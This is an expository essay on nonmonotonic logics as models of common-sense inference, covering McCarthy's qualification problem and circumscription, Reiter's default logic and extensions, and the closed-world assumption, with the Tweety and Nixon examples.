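# Nonmonotonic Logics as Models of Common-Sense Inference, and Why They Did Not Scale

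## Why everyday inference seemed to need a new logic

Nonmonotonic logics are formal systems in which a new premise can remove a conclusion that the old premises supported. Logicians and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) began to build them in the late 1970s because people ordinarily reason this way, and classical logic, the logic used in mathematics, doesn't allow it. Their long-term goal was a theory of common sense, the everyday knowledge of birds, boats, errands and other people that almost everyone has and that a machine acting in the world would need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) describes the main aim as an account of everyday reasoning that is about as precise, and as binding on the reasoner, as classical logic's account of mathematical reasoning.

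In the standard example, people who know that birds usually fly are told only that Tweety is a bird, and they conclude that Tweety flies. When they then learn that Tweety is a penguin, they withdraw the conclusion, even though Tweety is still a bird and birds still usually fly. A reasonable inference that the reasoner is prepared to withdraw on learning more is called a *defeasible inference*. A rule such as "birds fly", which holds unless there is reason to think the case is exceptional, is called a *default*.

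Almost all practical thinking relies on such inferences. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock points out that a wall which looks grey may be a white wall in dim light, and that someone who compares two clock towers by looking first at one and then at the other assumes that the first clock did not jump in the meantime. People can also drop a conclusion and later return to it. In *The Nature of Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, Morgan (2000) imagines a woman called Sarah who dislikes crowds and wonders whether to go to the mall. It is ten on a Wednesday morning, when adults are at work and children are at school, so she concludes that the mall will be quiet. Then she remembers that it is discount day for seniors, so she expects it to be crowded. Then she remembers a flu epidemic and an official warning to seniors to avoid crowds, so she again expects it to be quiet. Sarah changes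 her conclusion twice by adding premises, without rejecting any she stated earlier.

### Monotonicity

Classical logic cannot reproduce what Sarah does. Let Σ be a set of premises and φ a conclusion, and write Σ ⊢ φ for "φ follows from Σ". Classical consequence has the property of *monotonicity*:

If Σ ⊢ φ, then Σ ∪ Σ′ ⊢ φ, for any further set of premises Σ′.

In *Circumscription* (1980), the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy explained in two ways why adding premises never invalidates a conclusion in classical logic, first in terms of proofs and then in terms of truth. A proof is a sequence of sentences, each of which is a premise, an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier lines. Adding premises changes none of those lines, so a proof from the smaller set is also a proof from the larger one. The second explanation uses models. A model of a set of premises Σ is an interpretation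 that makes every sentence in Σ true, and Σ entails φ when φ is true in all of Σ's models. Adding premises can rule out models but can't introduce new ones, so φ is still true in all the models that remain.

From ∀x (Bird(x) → Flies(x)) and Bird(Tweety), classical logic yields Flies(Tweety). If we add Penguin(Tweety) and ∀x (Penguin(x) → ¬Flies(x)), we can also derive ¬Flies(Tweety). The first proof is still valid, so the theory now contains a contradiction, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. The only way to remove the contradiction within classical logic is to change the premises.

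### The qualification problem

Writing the exception into the rule, as in ∀x (Bird(x) ∧ ¬Penguin(x) → Flies(x)), restores consistency. But kiwis, ostriches, newly hatched chicks, birds with broken wings and birds in small boxes are exceptions too, and the list has no natural end. We also can't use the amended rule to conclude that Tweety flies until we have proved that Tweety is not a penguin. Each further exception makes the rule more accurate but harder to use, because it adds something else to disprove. A person who has heard only that Tweety is a bird can't prove any of this but still concludes that Tweety flies.

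McCarthy called this difficulty the *qualification problem* and illustrated it with a rowboat. Someone can use the boat to cross a river only if the oars and rowlocks are present, unbroken and compatible with each other. One could keep adding conditions until the rule was unusable in practice, and any listener could still think of one it left out. Taking more time would not complete the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, discussing laws of nature that admit exceptions, notes that nobody has met many of the exceptional cases and that people may be unable even to imagine them.

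McCarthy's fuller example was an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagines giving this puzzle to a man who proposes walking half a mile upstream to a bridge. When you object that there is no bridge, he replies that the puzzle doesn't say there isn't one. If you rule out bridges, he proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. If you tell him the solution, he objects that the boat may leak or that a sea monster may swallow it. Nothing is logically wrong with his objections, since the text of the puzzle excludes none of these things, but anyone who understands the puzzle excludes them all without being told to.

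McCarthy wanted a single general sentence, that a boat can be used to cross a river unless something prevents it, and a rule for assuming that nothing prevents it unless the known facts require otherwise. He admitted that the sentence alone is nearly empty, since it amounts to the claim that a tool can be used for its purpose unless it can't. The rule is needed to conclude that the boat can be used, and it is nonmonotonic because new facts can invalidate that conclusion. If someone adds that there is a bridge a mile upstream and that the boat has a leak, the usual solution no longer follows, even though the addition contradicts nothing in the puzzle.

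McCarthy argued against using probabilities instead, even though bridges and sea monsters are merely unlikely. He said that people settle on the ordinary reading of the puzzle before such possibilities occur to them. A probability calculation needs a range of possibilities to work on, and he wanted to explain how people arrive at that range. His argument seems right about how people first understand a problem, but it is less persuasive once the possibilities have been identified. By the end of the 1980s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*, fully quantitative probabilistic methods were clearly preferable to nonmonotonic logic in many applications.

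Morgan denies that everyday inference needs a special logic at all. On his account, a reasoner who learns that Tweety is a penguin revises her mental model of the world and then applies ordinary monotonic logic to the revised model. He also offers four proofs that a rational nonmonotonic logic is impossible. The first starts from a ranking of sets of sentences by how acceptable they are jointly. A defender of defaults can answer that the question about Tweety is what to expect given the evidence, not how acceptable the evidence is jointly. Morgan's positive account is harder to dismiss, but it mostly relocates the problem, because the reasoner still needs a way to decide which assumptions to include in the model and which to drop when she learns something new. Morgan thinks the principles for doing so are heuristics with empirical content, open to testing like any scientific generalisation.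 The nonmonotonic logicians bet that these principles shared enough form to support a logic.

### McCarthy's programme

McCarthy's work had been leading to this problem for two decades. In *Programs with Common Sense* (1959) he proposed a program called the advice taker, which would hold its knowledge as sentences in a formal language, deduce from them what to do, and do it. Earlier programs that manipulated formal languages, such as the Logic Theory Machine of Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, kept their problem-solving methods in the program code. McCarthy wanted to state as much of the method as possible in the language itself, so that anyone could improve the program's behaviour by telling it things, even with little or no knowledge of how it worked internally. He defined a program as having common sense if it deduces for itself a sufficiently wide class of the immediate consequences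 of what it is told and what it already knows. Learning from experience was the ultimate goal, but he argued that a program must be capable of being told something before it can learn it.

This is the root of *logicism* in AI, the view that common sense can be captured by stating knowledge in logic and deriving what follows. McCarthy's worked example was a man at his desk who has to get to the airport, and the deduction was supposed to conclude that he should walk to the car. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected from the first day. In *Discussion of the Paper*, he complained that the conclusion does not follow, because a taxi might be cheaper or the man could cancel the flight. He said that making the argument deductively sound would increase its complexity by many orders of magnitude. This was the qualification problem, raised twenty years early as a reason to doubt the whole enterprise.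 McCarthy replied that the model was deliberately simple. He thought that the conceptual difficulties already arose at that level, and that once they were solved it would be easy to make the model more complex. Much of the subject's later history bears on whether he was right.

A decade later, *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes 1969) divided intelligence into two parts. The *epistemological* part represents the world in a form where the solutions to problems follow from the facts expressed. The *heuristic* part finds those solutions and decides what to do. McCarthy and Hayes thought most AI research had so far gone into the heuristic part, and they devoted their paper to the epistemological part. They also sketched a program with no heuristic part, the Missouri program, which would only check proofs that a human experimenter gave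 it.

They called a representation epistemologically adequate only if someone could use it in practice to express the facts that people actually have. A description of the world as particles and forces might be true and still be useless for expressing the fact that John is at home, or that dogs chase cats. The first task, they wrote, was to take the common-sense picture of the world, however naive, and make it exact enough for a program to act on. The one alternative they saw was to let intelligent programs evolve by simulated natural selection, without anyone understanding them. They thought this was possible but dangerous, and less likely to succeed soon.

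Nonmonotonic logic belongs to the epistemological part. It is a theory of what follows from a body of common-sense knowledge, and it leaves open how a machine should work that out. This division let researchers feel justified in studying the first question and postponing the second. It also meant that a logic could correctly specify what follows and still be hopeless as a design for a program.

By the 1970s there were also practical reasons to want such a theory. An airline database that lists no direct flight from Detroit to Bologna answers "no" when asked about one, although it contains no sentence denying that the flight exists. Programs that kept track of the reasons for their beliefs could hold one belief because another was absent. Planning programs had to assume that most things stay as they are when an agent acts, which is hard to state in classical logic (the frame problem). In 1974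 the AI researcher Marvin Minsky listed failings of the logical approach, and the word "monotonicity" apparently first appeared in print there. Some logicians took the list as a challenge they could meet. In 1980 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published a double issue on nonmonotonic reasoning. *Origins of Answer-Set Programming* (Marek, Niemelä and Truszczyński, 2011) dates the launch of the field to three papers in that issue: McCarthy's on circumscription, Raymond Reiter's on default logic, and one by Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle that used a modal logic.

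### Describing reasoners and instructing them

Philosophers had come to the same subject independently. Aristotle held that practical matters depend on generalisations that are true only "for the most part", though his formal logic dealt with those that have no exceptions. In 1930 David Ross described obligations that bind unless a weightier one overrides them. H. L. A. Hart told the Aristotelian Society in 1949 that a claim to have a contract can meet every condition in the standard definition and still fail because of special circumstances. Roderick Chisholm applied Hart's word "defeasible" to the evidence of the senses. If something looks red, that is a good reason to believe it is red, until one learns that the light is red. Pollock says that AI researchers rediscovered the idea without knowing the philosophers' work, and the philosophers were likewise unaware of the work in AI. He believes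 he devised the first formal semantics for defeasible reasoning in 1979, but he did not publish it for years because he knew nothing of AI and thought nobody would be interested.

Pollock judged the AI theories to be mathematically sophisticated but epistemologically naive, and held that they could not be right as accounts of human cognition. Whether this criticism damages them depends on what they are for. A *descriptive* theory of default inference sets out how people reason, while a *normative* theory prescribes how an agent ought to reason, given what it knows. Philosophers of logic have long drawn this distinction. Wheeler (2008) contrasts the view, associated with John Stuart Mill, that the laws of logic govern thinking as physical laws govern events with Gottlob Frege's insistence that logic is a normative science.

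Descriptive and normative theories are tested against different evidence. If an experiment found that most people refuse to conclude that Tweety flies once they hear that Tweety has an unusual colour, that would count against a descriptive theory that predicted the conclusion. A normative theorist could say that the people were being too cautious. Much of the AI literature switches between the two kinds of theory without warning. Pelletier and Elio, in *What should default reasoning be, by default?* (1997), observe that researchers in the field justify their work by pointing to human skill at default reasoning, but then rely on their own intuitions about examples instead of studying what people do. In practice, researchers often judged a formalism by whether its author and a few colleagues found its answer to a bird puzzle sensible. Such judgements are weak evidence about how people in general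 reason, and not obviously strong evidence about how a machine should reason.

### Three senses of scale

The claim that nonmonotonic logics did not scale can mean at least three things, and they are largely independent of one another.

One difficulty is the time a machine needs to work out what follows from a theory as the theory grows. Bar-Hillel had already asked how a machine with millions of facts would pick out the ones that matter to a problem. Defaults make this harder. A classical proof can ignore any sentence it does not use, but a default applies only if nothing in the theory contradicts it, and checking that may require searching the whole theory.

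Writing knowledge down is also laborious. In his reply to Bar-Hillel, McCarthy remarked that nobody memorises a separate sentence for each pair of places in a county that one can drive between. A thousand places would give 499,500 pairs. General rules greatly reduce the number of sentences needed, but people still have to find the rules, state them and keep them consistent with each other, and there is a great deal of common-sense knowledge to cover.

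The last is correctness as the number of defaults grows. Sarah used three rules of thumb about the mall, each sensible by itself, and her answer depended on which of them prevailed. With twenty such rules, over a million combinations might bear on a single case, and no author can inspect them all. A set of defaults that gives the right answer in every example its author tried may give a wrong one, or none, when someone adds another default.

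Marek and his co-authors recall that researchers expected nonmonotonic logics to make knowledge concise to write, easy to extend without rewriting, and fast to reason with. Doubts began to surface around 1989, when the first international conference on knowledge representation met in Toronto. Complexity results were dispelling the hope of fast reasoning, and theories often supported several incompatible sets of beliefs with no guidance on how to choose among them. Researchers were also still testing their logics by hand, on examples about as small as the one about Tweety the bird.

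## Default rules and the belief sets they generate

Reiter's answer to the qualification problem was to keep classical logic and add new rules of inference. An ordinary rule lets a reasoner derive one sentence once she has derived certain others. The rules in Reiter's *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1979) also depend on what she has not derived, and he treated their conclusions as defeasible beliefs. Erik Sandewall had suggested rules of the form "from A, unless B, infer C" in 1972. According to Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, Sandewall had already noticed that such rules can lead to more than one set of conclusions. Reiter worked out exactly which sets of conclusions a collection of such rules supports.

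### The form of a default

Reiter wrote a default as

A : B / C

where A is the *prerequisite*, B the *justification* and C the *conclusion*, all of them sentences of first-order logic. The rule means: if you believe A, and B is consistent with what you believe, then believe C. A default may have several justifications, and then each of them has to be consistent with your beliefs. "Birds fly" becomes

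Bird(x) : Flies(x) / Flies(x)

A default with a variable is shorthand for all its instances, so a theory that mentions Tweety and Sam has one rule for each of them.

"Justification" is a slightly misleading word, because nobody needs any evidence for B. It is enough that nothing counts decisively against it. Antoniou, in *A Tutorial on Default Logics*, gives the example of German football organisers, who assume that a game will take place unless there is snow in the stadium:

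Football : ¬Snow / TakesPlace

The default lets them assume that there will be no snow, where a classical rule would make them prove it first.

Defaults carry no probabilities, and a good default need not describe what usually happens. Antoniou's example is the presumption of innocence, Accused(x) : Innocent(x) / Innocent(x). A court would have reason to follow this rule even if most defendants were guilty, because convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one.

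A *default theory* is a pair (W, D), where W is a set of ordinary sentences that the reasoner takes as certain and D is a set of defaults.

### Consistent with what?

The main difficulty is defining "what you believe", which has to include more than W. Suppose that friends of friends are usually friends, and that Tom is a friend of Bob, Bob of Sally, and Sally of Tina. To conclude that Tom is a friend of Tina, we first have to conclude by default that he is a friend of Sally, which is not in W. Testing justifications against W alone can also produce contradictions. If members of the Green party usually dislike cars and members of a motoring club usually like them, we would conclude that someone who belongs to both likes and dislikes cars, since W contradicts neither conclusion.

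We could instead test each justification against everything concluded so far. That blocks the contradiction about cars, but it fails for other defaults. Let ⊤ be a sentence that is always true, so that a default with ⊤ as its prerequisite needs no prior belief, and take the two defaults

⊤ : q / r  and  ⊤ : p / ¬q

Suppose one default lets us conclude r if q is consistent with our beliefs, and another lets us conclude ¬q if p is consistent with them. If we begin with the first, we come to believe r on the assumption that q may be true. The second default still applies, because nothing rules out p, and it gives us ¬q. We now believe r because of an assumption that we reject. To avoid this, a justification has to be consistent with the *final* set of beliefs. This requirement is circular, because the final set depends on which defaults apply.

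Reiter calls an acceptable final set of beliefs an *extension*. An extension should contain W, every classical consequence of its own members, and the conclusion of every default that applies to it. These requirements are too weak, even if we accept only the smallest sets that meet them. Antoniou shows this with a theory whose only fact is that someone is Australian and whose only default is that Australians drink beer. The set containing "she is Australian", "she does not drink beer" and all their consequences meets every requirement, because it contradicts the default's justification and so the default does not apply. No smaller set inside it meets them all. Yet nothing in the theory suggests that she avoids beer, and an extension should contain only beliefs that can be derived from W and the defaults that apply.

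Reiter solved both problems with one definition. For any set of sentences S, let Γ(S) be the smallest set U such that:

1. U contains W;
2. U contains every classical consequence of U;
3. for every default A : B / C in D, if U contains A and S does not entail ¬B, then U contains C.

A set E is an extension of (W, D) exactly when E = Γ(E).

Condition 3 uses two different sets. The prerequisite must be in U, which we build up from W, but the justification must be consistent with S, which we chose beforehand. To test a guess S, we discard every default whose justification contradicts S and treat each remaining default as an ordinary rule, "from A infer C", without checking consistency again. We then derive everything we can from W. If the result is exactly S, then S is an extension. Such a set is a *fixed point* of Γ, because Γ maps it to itself. The set in which the Australian does not drink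 beer fails this test, because it eliminates the only default, and W alone yields only that she is Australian.

The definition is circular in that E appears on both sides of the equation, as x does in x = x² − 2. It is still meaningful, and we can use it to check whether a given set is an extension, but it doesn't provide a way to build one. A theory may have several extensions or none. Reiter narrowed the search by proving that every extension consists of the classical consequences of W together with the conclusions of some of the defaults. A theory with n defaults, counting each instance separately, therefore has at most 2ⁿ candidates.

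### Three small theories

Cn(X) is the set of all classical consequences of X. In the simplest theory about Tweety, W contains only Bird(Tweety), and D contains only the instance of "birds fly" for Tweety. This theory has two candidate belief sets.

- Guess Cn({Bird(Tweety)}), which leaves open whether Tweety flies. The justification Flies(Tweety) is consistent with this guess, so the default becomes an ordinary rule and yields Flies(Tweety). The result is larger than the guess, so the guess fails.
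- Guess Cn({Bird(Tweety), Flies(Tweety)}). The justification is again consistent with the guess, and the derivation again yields Flies(Tweety). The result equals the guess.

The theory has one extension, and in it Tweety flies. If we add ¬Flies(Tweety) to W, the default's justification contradicts any set that contains W, so the default no longer applies and the only extension is Cn(W). Adding the premise removes the conclusion that Tweety flies, and the theory remains consistent.

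The second theory is the *Nixon diamond*, named after the shape of its diagram. Quakers are usually pacifists, Republicans are usually not, and Richard Nixon was both. W contains Quaker(Nixon) and Republican(Nixon), and the relevant defaults are

Quaker(Nixon) : Pacifist(Nixon) / Pacifist(Nixon)
Republican(Nixon) : ¬Pacifist(Nixon) / ¬Pacifist(Nixon)

Two defaults give four candidates.

| What the guess adds to W | Defaults that remain | What we can derive beyond W | Extension? |
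|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Both | A contradiction, hence everything | No |
| Pacifist | Quaker default | Pacifist | Yes |
| ¬Pacifist | Republican default | ¬Pacifist | Yes |
| Both, hence everything | Neither | Nothing | No |

The theory has two extensions, one in which Nixon was a pacifist and one in which he was not. A reasoner may adopt either, but Reiter's definition doesn't let her leave the matter open, because an extension must use every default that applies to it. If we write a bird's exception as its own default, such as "penguins don't fly", we also get two extensions for a penguin, although most people feel that the rule about penguins should take priority.

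In the third theory W is empty and the only default is

⊤ : a / ¬a

which allows us to conclude that a is false provided that a might be true. If we guess a set that doesn't contain ¬a, the default remains and yields ¬a, so the guess was too small. If we guess a set that contains ¬a, the default drops out and nothing yields ¬a, so the guess was too large. There is no extension.

No one would write this rule on purpose, but several reasonable-looking defaults can combine to the same effect. If we add this default to the theory about Tweety, with *a* standing for something unrelated to birds, the combined theory has no extension either, and we can no longer conclude that Tweety flies. This is a serious weakness for a large collection of defaults written by many authors, because one faulty rule can block unrelated conclusions.

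### Normal defaults

To avoid this problem, Reiter singled out *normal* defaults, whose justification is the same as their conclusion, as in A : B / B. The rules about birds, Quakers and Republicans are all normal. A theory with only normal defaults always has at least one extension, which we can construct without guessing. We start with W and put the defaults in any order. We then find the first default in the list whose prerequisite we already believe and whose conclusion we neither believe nor disbelieve, add its conclusion, draw the classical consequences, and return to the top of the list. When no such default remains, the beliefs form an extension.

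This works because a normal default assumes only what it concludes. Once we have added B to our beliefs, no later step can add ¬B, since every step checks for consistency first, so later steps can't contradict the assumption behind an earlier one. Different orderings can lead to different extensions, and every extension comes from some ordering. In the Nixon diamond, the default that comes earlier in the list determines whether we conclude that Nixon is a pacifist. Mott's *Default non-monotonic logic* treats only normal defaults and describes the whole logic as a process in which each step depends on the steps already taken.

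Normal theories have another useful property, *semi-monotonicity*. If E is an extension of a normal theory, adding more normal defaults produces a theory with an extension that contains E. A program can therefore show that a sentence belongs to some extension by using only the defaults that help to derive it. Reiter used this property to give a complete proof method for normal defaults and showed how to connect it to a standard theorem prover. However, semi-monotonicity does not prevent new defaults from creating rival extensions. If we have only the rule about Quakers, Nixon is a pacifist in the sole extension. Adding the rule about Republicans preserves that extension but creates another.

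Mott thought that non-normal defaults added much complexity for little benefit. Brewka and colleagues disagree, arguing that they are needed to represent how defaults interact. The football rule shows that the choice matters even in a simple case. Its justification, ¬Snow, differs from its conclusion, so it is not normal. Antoniou also gives a normal version, in which games usually take place and a strict rule states that they do not take place in snow. In the original version, the organisers conclude that the game will take place and form no belief about the weather. In the normal version, they also conclude, by the strict rule, that it will not snow.

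Another way to guarantee that every theory has an extension is to change the definition of an extension. In 1988 Witold Lukaszewicz proposed that a default should apply only if its conclusion is also consistent with its own justification and with the justifications of all the defaults already applied. Under this definition, the default ⊤ : a / ¬a never applies, every theory has an extension, and theories with only normal defaults have the same extensions as under Reiter's definition.

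### Sceptical and credulous inference

In classical logic, a set of premises has a single set of consequences, but a default theory gives a collection of extensions, and there are two standard definitions of what follows from it. Under *sceptical inference*, a sentence follows if it belongs to every extension, and under *credulous inference*, it follows if it belongs to at least one. The two definitions agree for the Tweety theory, which has only one extension. They differ for the Nixon theory, where neither gives a very useful answer.

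The sceptical reasoner learns nothing from the defaults about whether Nixon was a pacifist. In *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, Hanks and McDermott note that the theory yields only the original facts and logical truths such as "Nixon is a pacifist or he is not". They don't blame the logic for this, because it is hard to see what else anyone could conclude about Nixon from these premises. They worry about theories that have one plainly intended extension and another that nobody intended. Sceptical inference then discards every conclusion on which the two disagree, including the ones the author wrote the theory to obtain. Sceptical inference is also awkward because adding one of its conclusions to the theory as a fact can stop another from following.

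The credulous reasoner accepts that Nixon was a pacifist and also that he was not. She can't accept the conjunction, since no extension contains it, so her conclusions are not closed under classical logic. If she has to decide whether to invite Nixon to a peace rally, her conclusions support either choice.

Credulous inference is more useful when the extensions are alternatives to choose from than when they are rival accounts of the facts. Brewka and colleagues mention diagnosis and planning, where each extension may represent a different solution. A planner who finds two routes to the airport can take either, even if neither belongs to every plan. The number of extensions grows quickly, however. With ten people who are each both Quaker and Republican, the theory has 1,024 extensions, one for each way of settling the ten cases.

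Sceptical inference can also seem too bold. Suppose that Quakers tend to be doves and Republicans tend to be hawks, that nobody is both a dove and a hawk, and that both groups tend to be politically active. Nixon is a dove in one extension and a hawk in the other, but he is politically active in both, so the sceptical reasoner concludes that he is politically active. She accepts neither argument for this conclusion, because one relies on his being a dove and the other on his being a hawk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a *floating conclusion* and reports John Horty's view that such conclusions are acceptable when the value of having an answer outweighs the harm from errors. On this view, the right kind of inference depends partly on the stakes, which a default theory does not include.

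### Choosing an extension

Reiter used neither of these definitions of what follows from a default theory. As Hanks and McDermott describe his view, default reasoning means selecting one extension and reasoning inside it until new information forces a change of belief and the selection of another. This is a plausible account of how people reason. Someone who has decided that Nixon was a pacifist draws further conclusions from that belief without considering the alternative at every step, and she changes her mind if she later reads about his conduct of a war.

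Hanks and McDermott found the idea of reasoning within a single extension appealing but unworkable. They objected that there is no way to isolate one extension, and so no procedure for listing the extensions or testing what holds in a particular one. Reiter's proof method establishes only that a sentence belongs to some extension. If a program uses it to show that Nixon was a pacifist, and again to show that someone else was not, there may be no extension that contains both conclusions. Hanks and McDermott therefore adopted the sceptical definition, under which a sentence follows only if it belongs to every extension, as their test of whether a logic represents a problem correctly.

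Their objection is strongest for theories in full first-order logic, where no general procedure can even confirm that a given sentence is a default consequence. For a finite theory without variables, a program can find an extension, though perhaps slowly, and then answer every question from it. But if the program stops at the first extension it finds, the result depends on the order in which it tried the defaults, so two programs with the same facts and defaults may reach opposite conclusions about whether Nixon is a pacifist.

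Mott knew of no principled way to choose. He observed that the choice seems to require common sense, which is what the logic was meant to provide. He also complained that it is hard to tell what a set of defaults commits its author to. If one default lets us infer wind from rain and another lets us infer rain from wind, we can judge whether they are reasonable only by working out their consequences together with everything else in the theory, which he thought feasible only in simple cases.

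## Assuming that as little as possible is abnormal

Default logic adds rules of inference to classical logic. McCarthy instead kept the classical rules and strengthened the premises by assuming that the only exceptions are those the known facts require. Database designers already relied on a simpler assumption of the same kind.

### The closed-world assumption

When an airline database lists no flight, it returns "no" on the assumption that whatever is not recorded or derivable as true is false. Reiter (1977) called this the *closed-world assumption* in *On Closed World Data Bases*.

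The assumption saves a great deal of writing. One of Reiter's examples has four teachers and three students, and the database lists the four pairs in which the teacher teaches the student. Under classical logic, a query for the teachers who don't teach student B returns no names, because nothing in the database implies that any particular teacher doesn't teach B. Without the assumption, someone would have to enter the eight negative facts by hand, and in a realistic database the negative facts far outnumber the positive ones.

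Let DB be the database. For every predicate P and every list c of named objects such that DB ⊬ P(c), we add ¬P(c). The answers to a query are whatever follows classically from DB and these additions. This inference is nonmonotonic, since entering a new flight removes the earlier conclusion that there was no such flight. It is also reliable only when the records are complete. If the school doesn't know whether a certain teacher teaches student C, a missing entry should not count as a "no".

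The assumption can fail when the database contains an "or". Suppose we know only P(a) ∨ P(b), for instance, that a flight goes to Toulouse or to Lyon. We can derive neither alternative, so we add the denial of both and contradict the database. Reiter proved that this never happens in a consistent *Horn* database, whose rules may have several conditions but no alternatives in their conclusions. Many databases have this form, and the programming language Prolog, in which "not" means "not provable", grew out of such rules. But common-sense knowledge contains many alternatives and concerns many things that nobody has named.

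### Circumscription

McCarthy's method, *circumscription*, applies to any finite set of first-order sentences and to whichever predicates the user selects. To circumscribe a predicate P is to assume that the only things that satisfy P are those that have to, given the facts. Let A(P) be a sentence that combines all the facts, and let A(P′) be the same sentence with another predicate P′ in place of P. The circumscription of P is

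A(P) ∧ ∀P′ [ (A(P′) ∧ ∀x (P′(x) → P(x))) → ∀x (P(x) → P′(x)) ]

The first part repeats the facts. The second part rules out any smaller replacement for P that also fits the facts. If a replacement P′ fits the facts, and everything that satisfies P′ also satisfies P, then P and P′ must apply to exactly the same things. Because the formula generalises over predicates as well as individuals, it belongs to second-order logic, which has no complete proof procedure.

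In McCarthy's simplest example, the facts are that A, B and C are blocks. Let P′(x) mean that x is A, B or C. This P′ fits the facts and applies only to blocks, so we can conclude from the formula that A, B and C are the only blocks. If we add that D is a block, P′ no longer fits the facts and we lose the conclusion. If we know only that A is a block or B is a block, we can conclude that A is the only block or B is the only block. This kind of "or" leads to a contradiction under the closed-world assumption, but not under circumscription. However, circumscription turns it into "one or the other and not both", which is sometimes wrong. For example, a coin dropped on a chessboard touches a black square or a white one, and it may well touch both.

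We can also describe circumscription in terms of models. One model is smaller than another if they have the same objects and differ only in which objects satisfy P, and those that satisfy P in the first are a proper subset of those that satisfy it in the second. A *minimal model* of the facts is one for which no smaller model of the facts exists. The models of the circumscription formula are exactly these minimal models, so a sentence follows by circumscription when it is true in all of them.

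Circumscription is nonmonotonic because a new premise may eliminate the minimal models. Larger models can then become minimal, and an earlier conclusion may be false in them.

McCarthy denied that circumscription is a nonmonotonic logic. He saw it as a way to get an additional sentence from a body of facts, after which all the reasoning is classical. That sentence is a conjecture, only as reliable as the assumption that we have taken all relevant facts into account.

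### What the river puzzle leaves out

McCarthy wanted circumscription to rule out the bridges and sea monsters that someone might propose in response to the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. The AI researcher Saul Amarel had represented each stage of the puzzle by three numbers, for the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, so the puzzle begins at 331 and ends at 000. This notation cannot represent a bridge or a leak. McCarthy asked what justifies the step from the English text to the three numbers, since it does not follow by classical logic. He answered that we circumscribe the text together with our common knowledge about boats. Neither requires a bridge, so we conclude that there is none.

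The same reasoning seems to show that there are no oars, because the puzzle doesn't mention oars either. McCarthy avoided this with his general sentence that a boat can be used unless something prevents it. Missing oars then count as one of the things that might prevent the crossing, along with leaks and sea monsters. Circumscribing "prevents" excludes them all, because the facts don't imply that any of them exist.

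One drawback is that the theory has to treat "something wrong with the boat" as an object. McCarthy thought this reasonable because people do the same in ordinary language. He challenged anyone who disagreed to find another way to express "Besides leakiness, there is something else wrong with the boat". A more serious difficulty is that the conclusions depend on the choice of predicates. If we minimise oars, we conclude that the boat is useless, but if we minimise lacks of oars, we conclude that it works. McCarthy recognised this and compared choosing predicates to choosing a coordinate system in physics, although a physicist can change coordinates without changing the predictions.

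By convention, a puzzle includes everything relevant, so a solver can take the circumscription for granted. Someone who met these six travellers at a real river should treat it as a hypothesis. Everyday speech relies on similar conventions. McCarthy (1985), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, imagines hiring someone to build a bird cage. If the builder leaves off the top, the customer doesn't have to pay, even if he never mentioned that his bird could fly. If the bird is a penguin and the customer complains that the top was a waste of money, a judge will side with the builder, because the customer should have said that the bird couldn't fly. The convention that a bird can fly unless someone says otherwise would be valid even if most caged birds were flightless.

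### Abnormal birds

In 1982 Minsky challenged the advocates of logic to formalise what people know about which birds can fly. McCarthy responded with a single predicate, ab, for "abnormal". "Birds fly" becomes

∀x (Bird(x) ∧ ¬ab(x) → Flies(x))

We add Bird(Tweety) and minimise ab. Nothing requires Tweety to be abnormal, so it seems to follow that Tweety flies. Whether it does depends on which models we compare. If Tweety is the only object, three kinds of model satisfy the axioms. (A normal Tweety that doesn't fly would violate the rule.)

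| Tweety is | Minimal if Flies is fixed? | Minimal if Flies may vary? |
|---|---|---|
| normal and flies | Yes | Yes |
| abnormal and flies | No | No |
| abnormal and doesn't fly | Yes | No |

McCarthy's 1980 definition compares only models that agree on every predicate except the one being minimised. The abnormal flier is not minimal, because the normal flier is a smaller model with the same set of fliers. But no model is smaller than the abnormal non-flier, because making Tweety normal would require making Tweety fly, and the definition does not let us change which birds fly. The normal flier and the abnormal non-flier are therefore both minimal, so we can't conclude that Tweety flies.

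In the revised version, the user also lists predicates that may *vary* while ab is minimised. If A(ab, Flies) combines the axioms, the formula becomes

A(ab, Flies) ∧ ∀ab′ ∀Flies′ [ (A(ab′, Flies′) ∧ ∀x (ab′(x) → ab(x))) → ∀x (ab(x) → ab′(x)) ]

We can now compare the model in which Tweety is normal and flies with the one in which Tweety is abnormal and doesn't. The first has less abnormality, so it is the only minimal model, and we conclude that Tweety flies. McCarthy likened this to minimisation in calculus, where we adjust some variables to minimise a quantity and hold the parameters constant. If we later add that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins don't fly, Tweety is abnormal in every model. We then no longer conclude that Tweety flies, and the theory stays consistent.

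One all-purpose kind of abnormality would be too crude, since a bird that can't fly presumably still has feathers. McCarthy therefore applied ab to *aspects* of things. His worked example has five axioms:

- Things don't fly unless they are abnormal in aspect 1.
- Birds are abnormal in aspect 1.
- Birds fly unless they are abnormal in aspect 2.
- Ostriches are abnormal in aspect 2.
- Ostriches don't fly unless they are abnormal in aspect 3.

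If we minimise ab, let Flies vary and fix which things are birds and ostriches, the fliers are exactly the birds that are not ostriches. McCarthy checked the proof in 21 steps with EKL, an interactive theorem prover. He had to supply the replacements for ab and Flies himself, and he said finding the one for Flies took only "wishful thinking", because he already knew which animals he wanted to fly. No program at the time could reason with circumscription without human help.

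### Who chooses the policy?

The user of circumscription has to choose a *circumscription policy*, which specifies which predicates to minimise, which to vary, and which kinds of abnormality to minimise first. A poor policy can have absurd results. In McCarthy's theory, every bird is an abnormal thing, because most things don't fly. If we let Bird vary, we can reduce abnormality by having fewer birds. With his full set of axioms, the only birds left are penguins, canaries and ostriches, and if we let those predicates vary too, there are no birds at all. McCarthy sensibly preferred to fix Bird, because people settle whether something is a bird before they ask whether it flies, though nothing in the axioms requires this.

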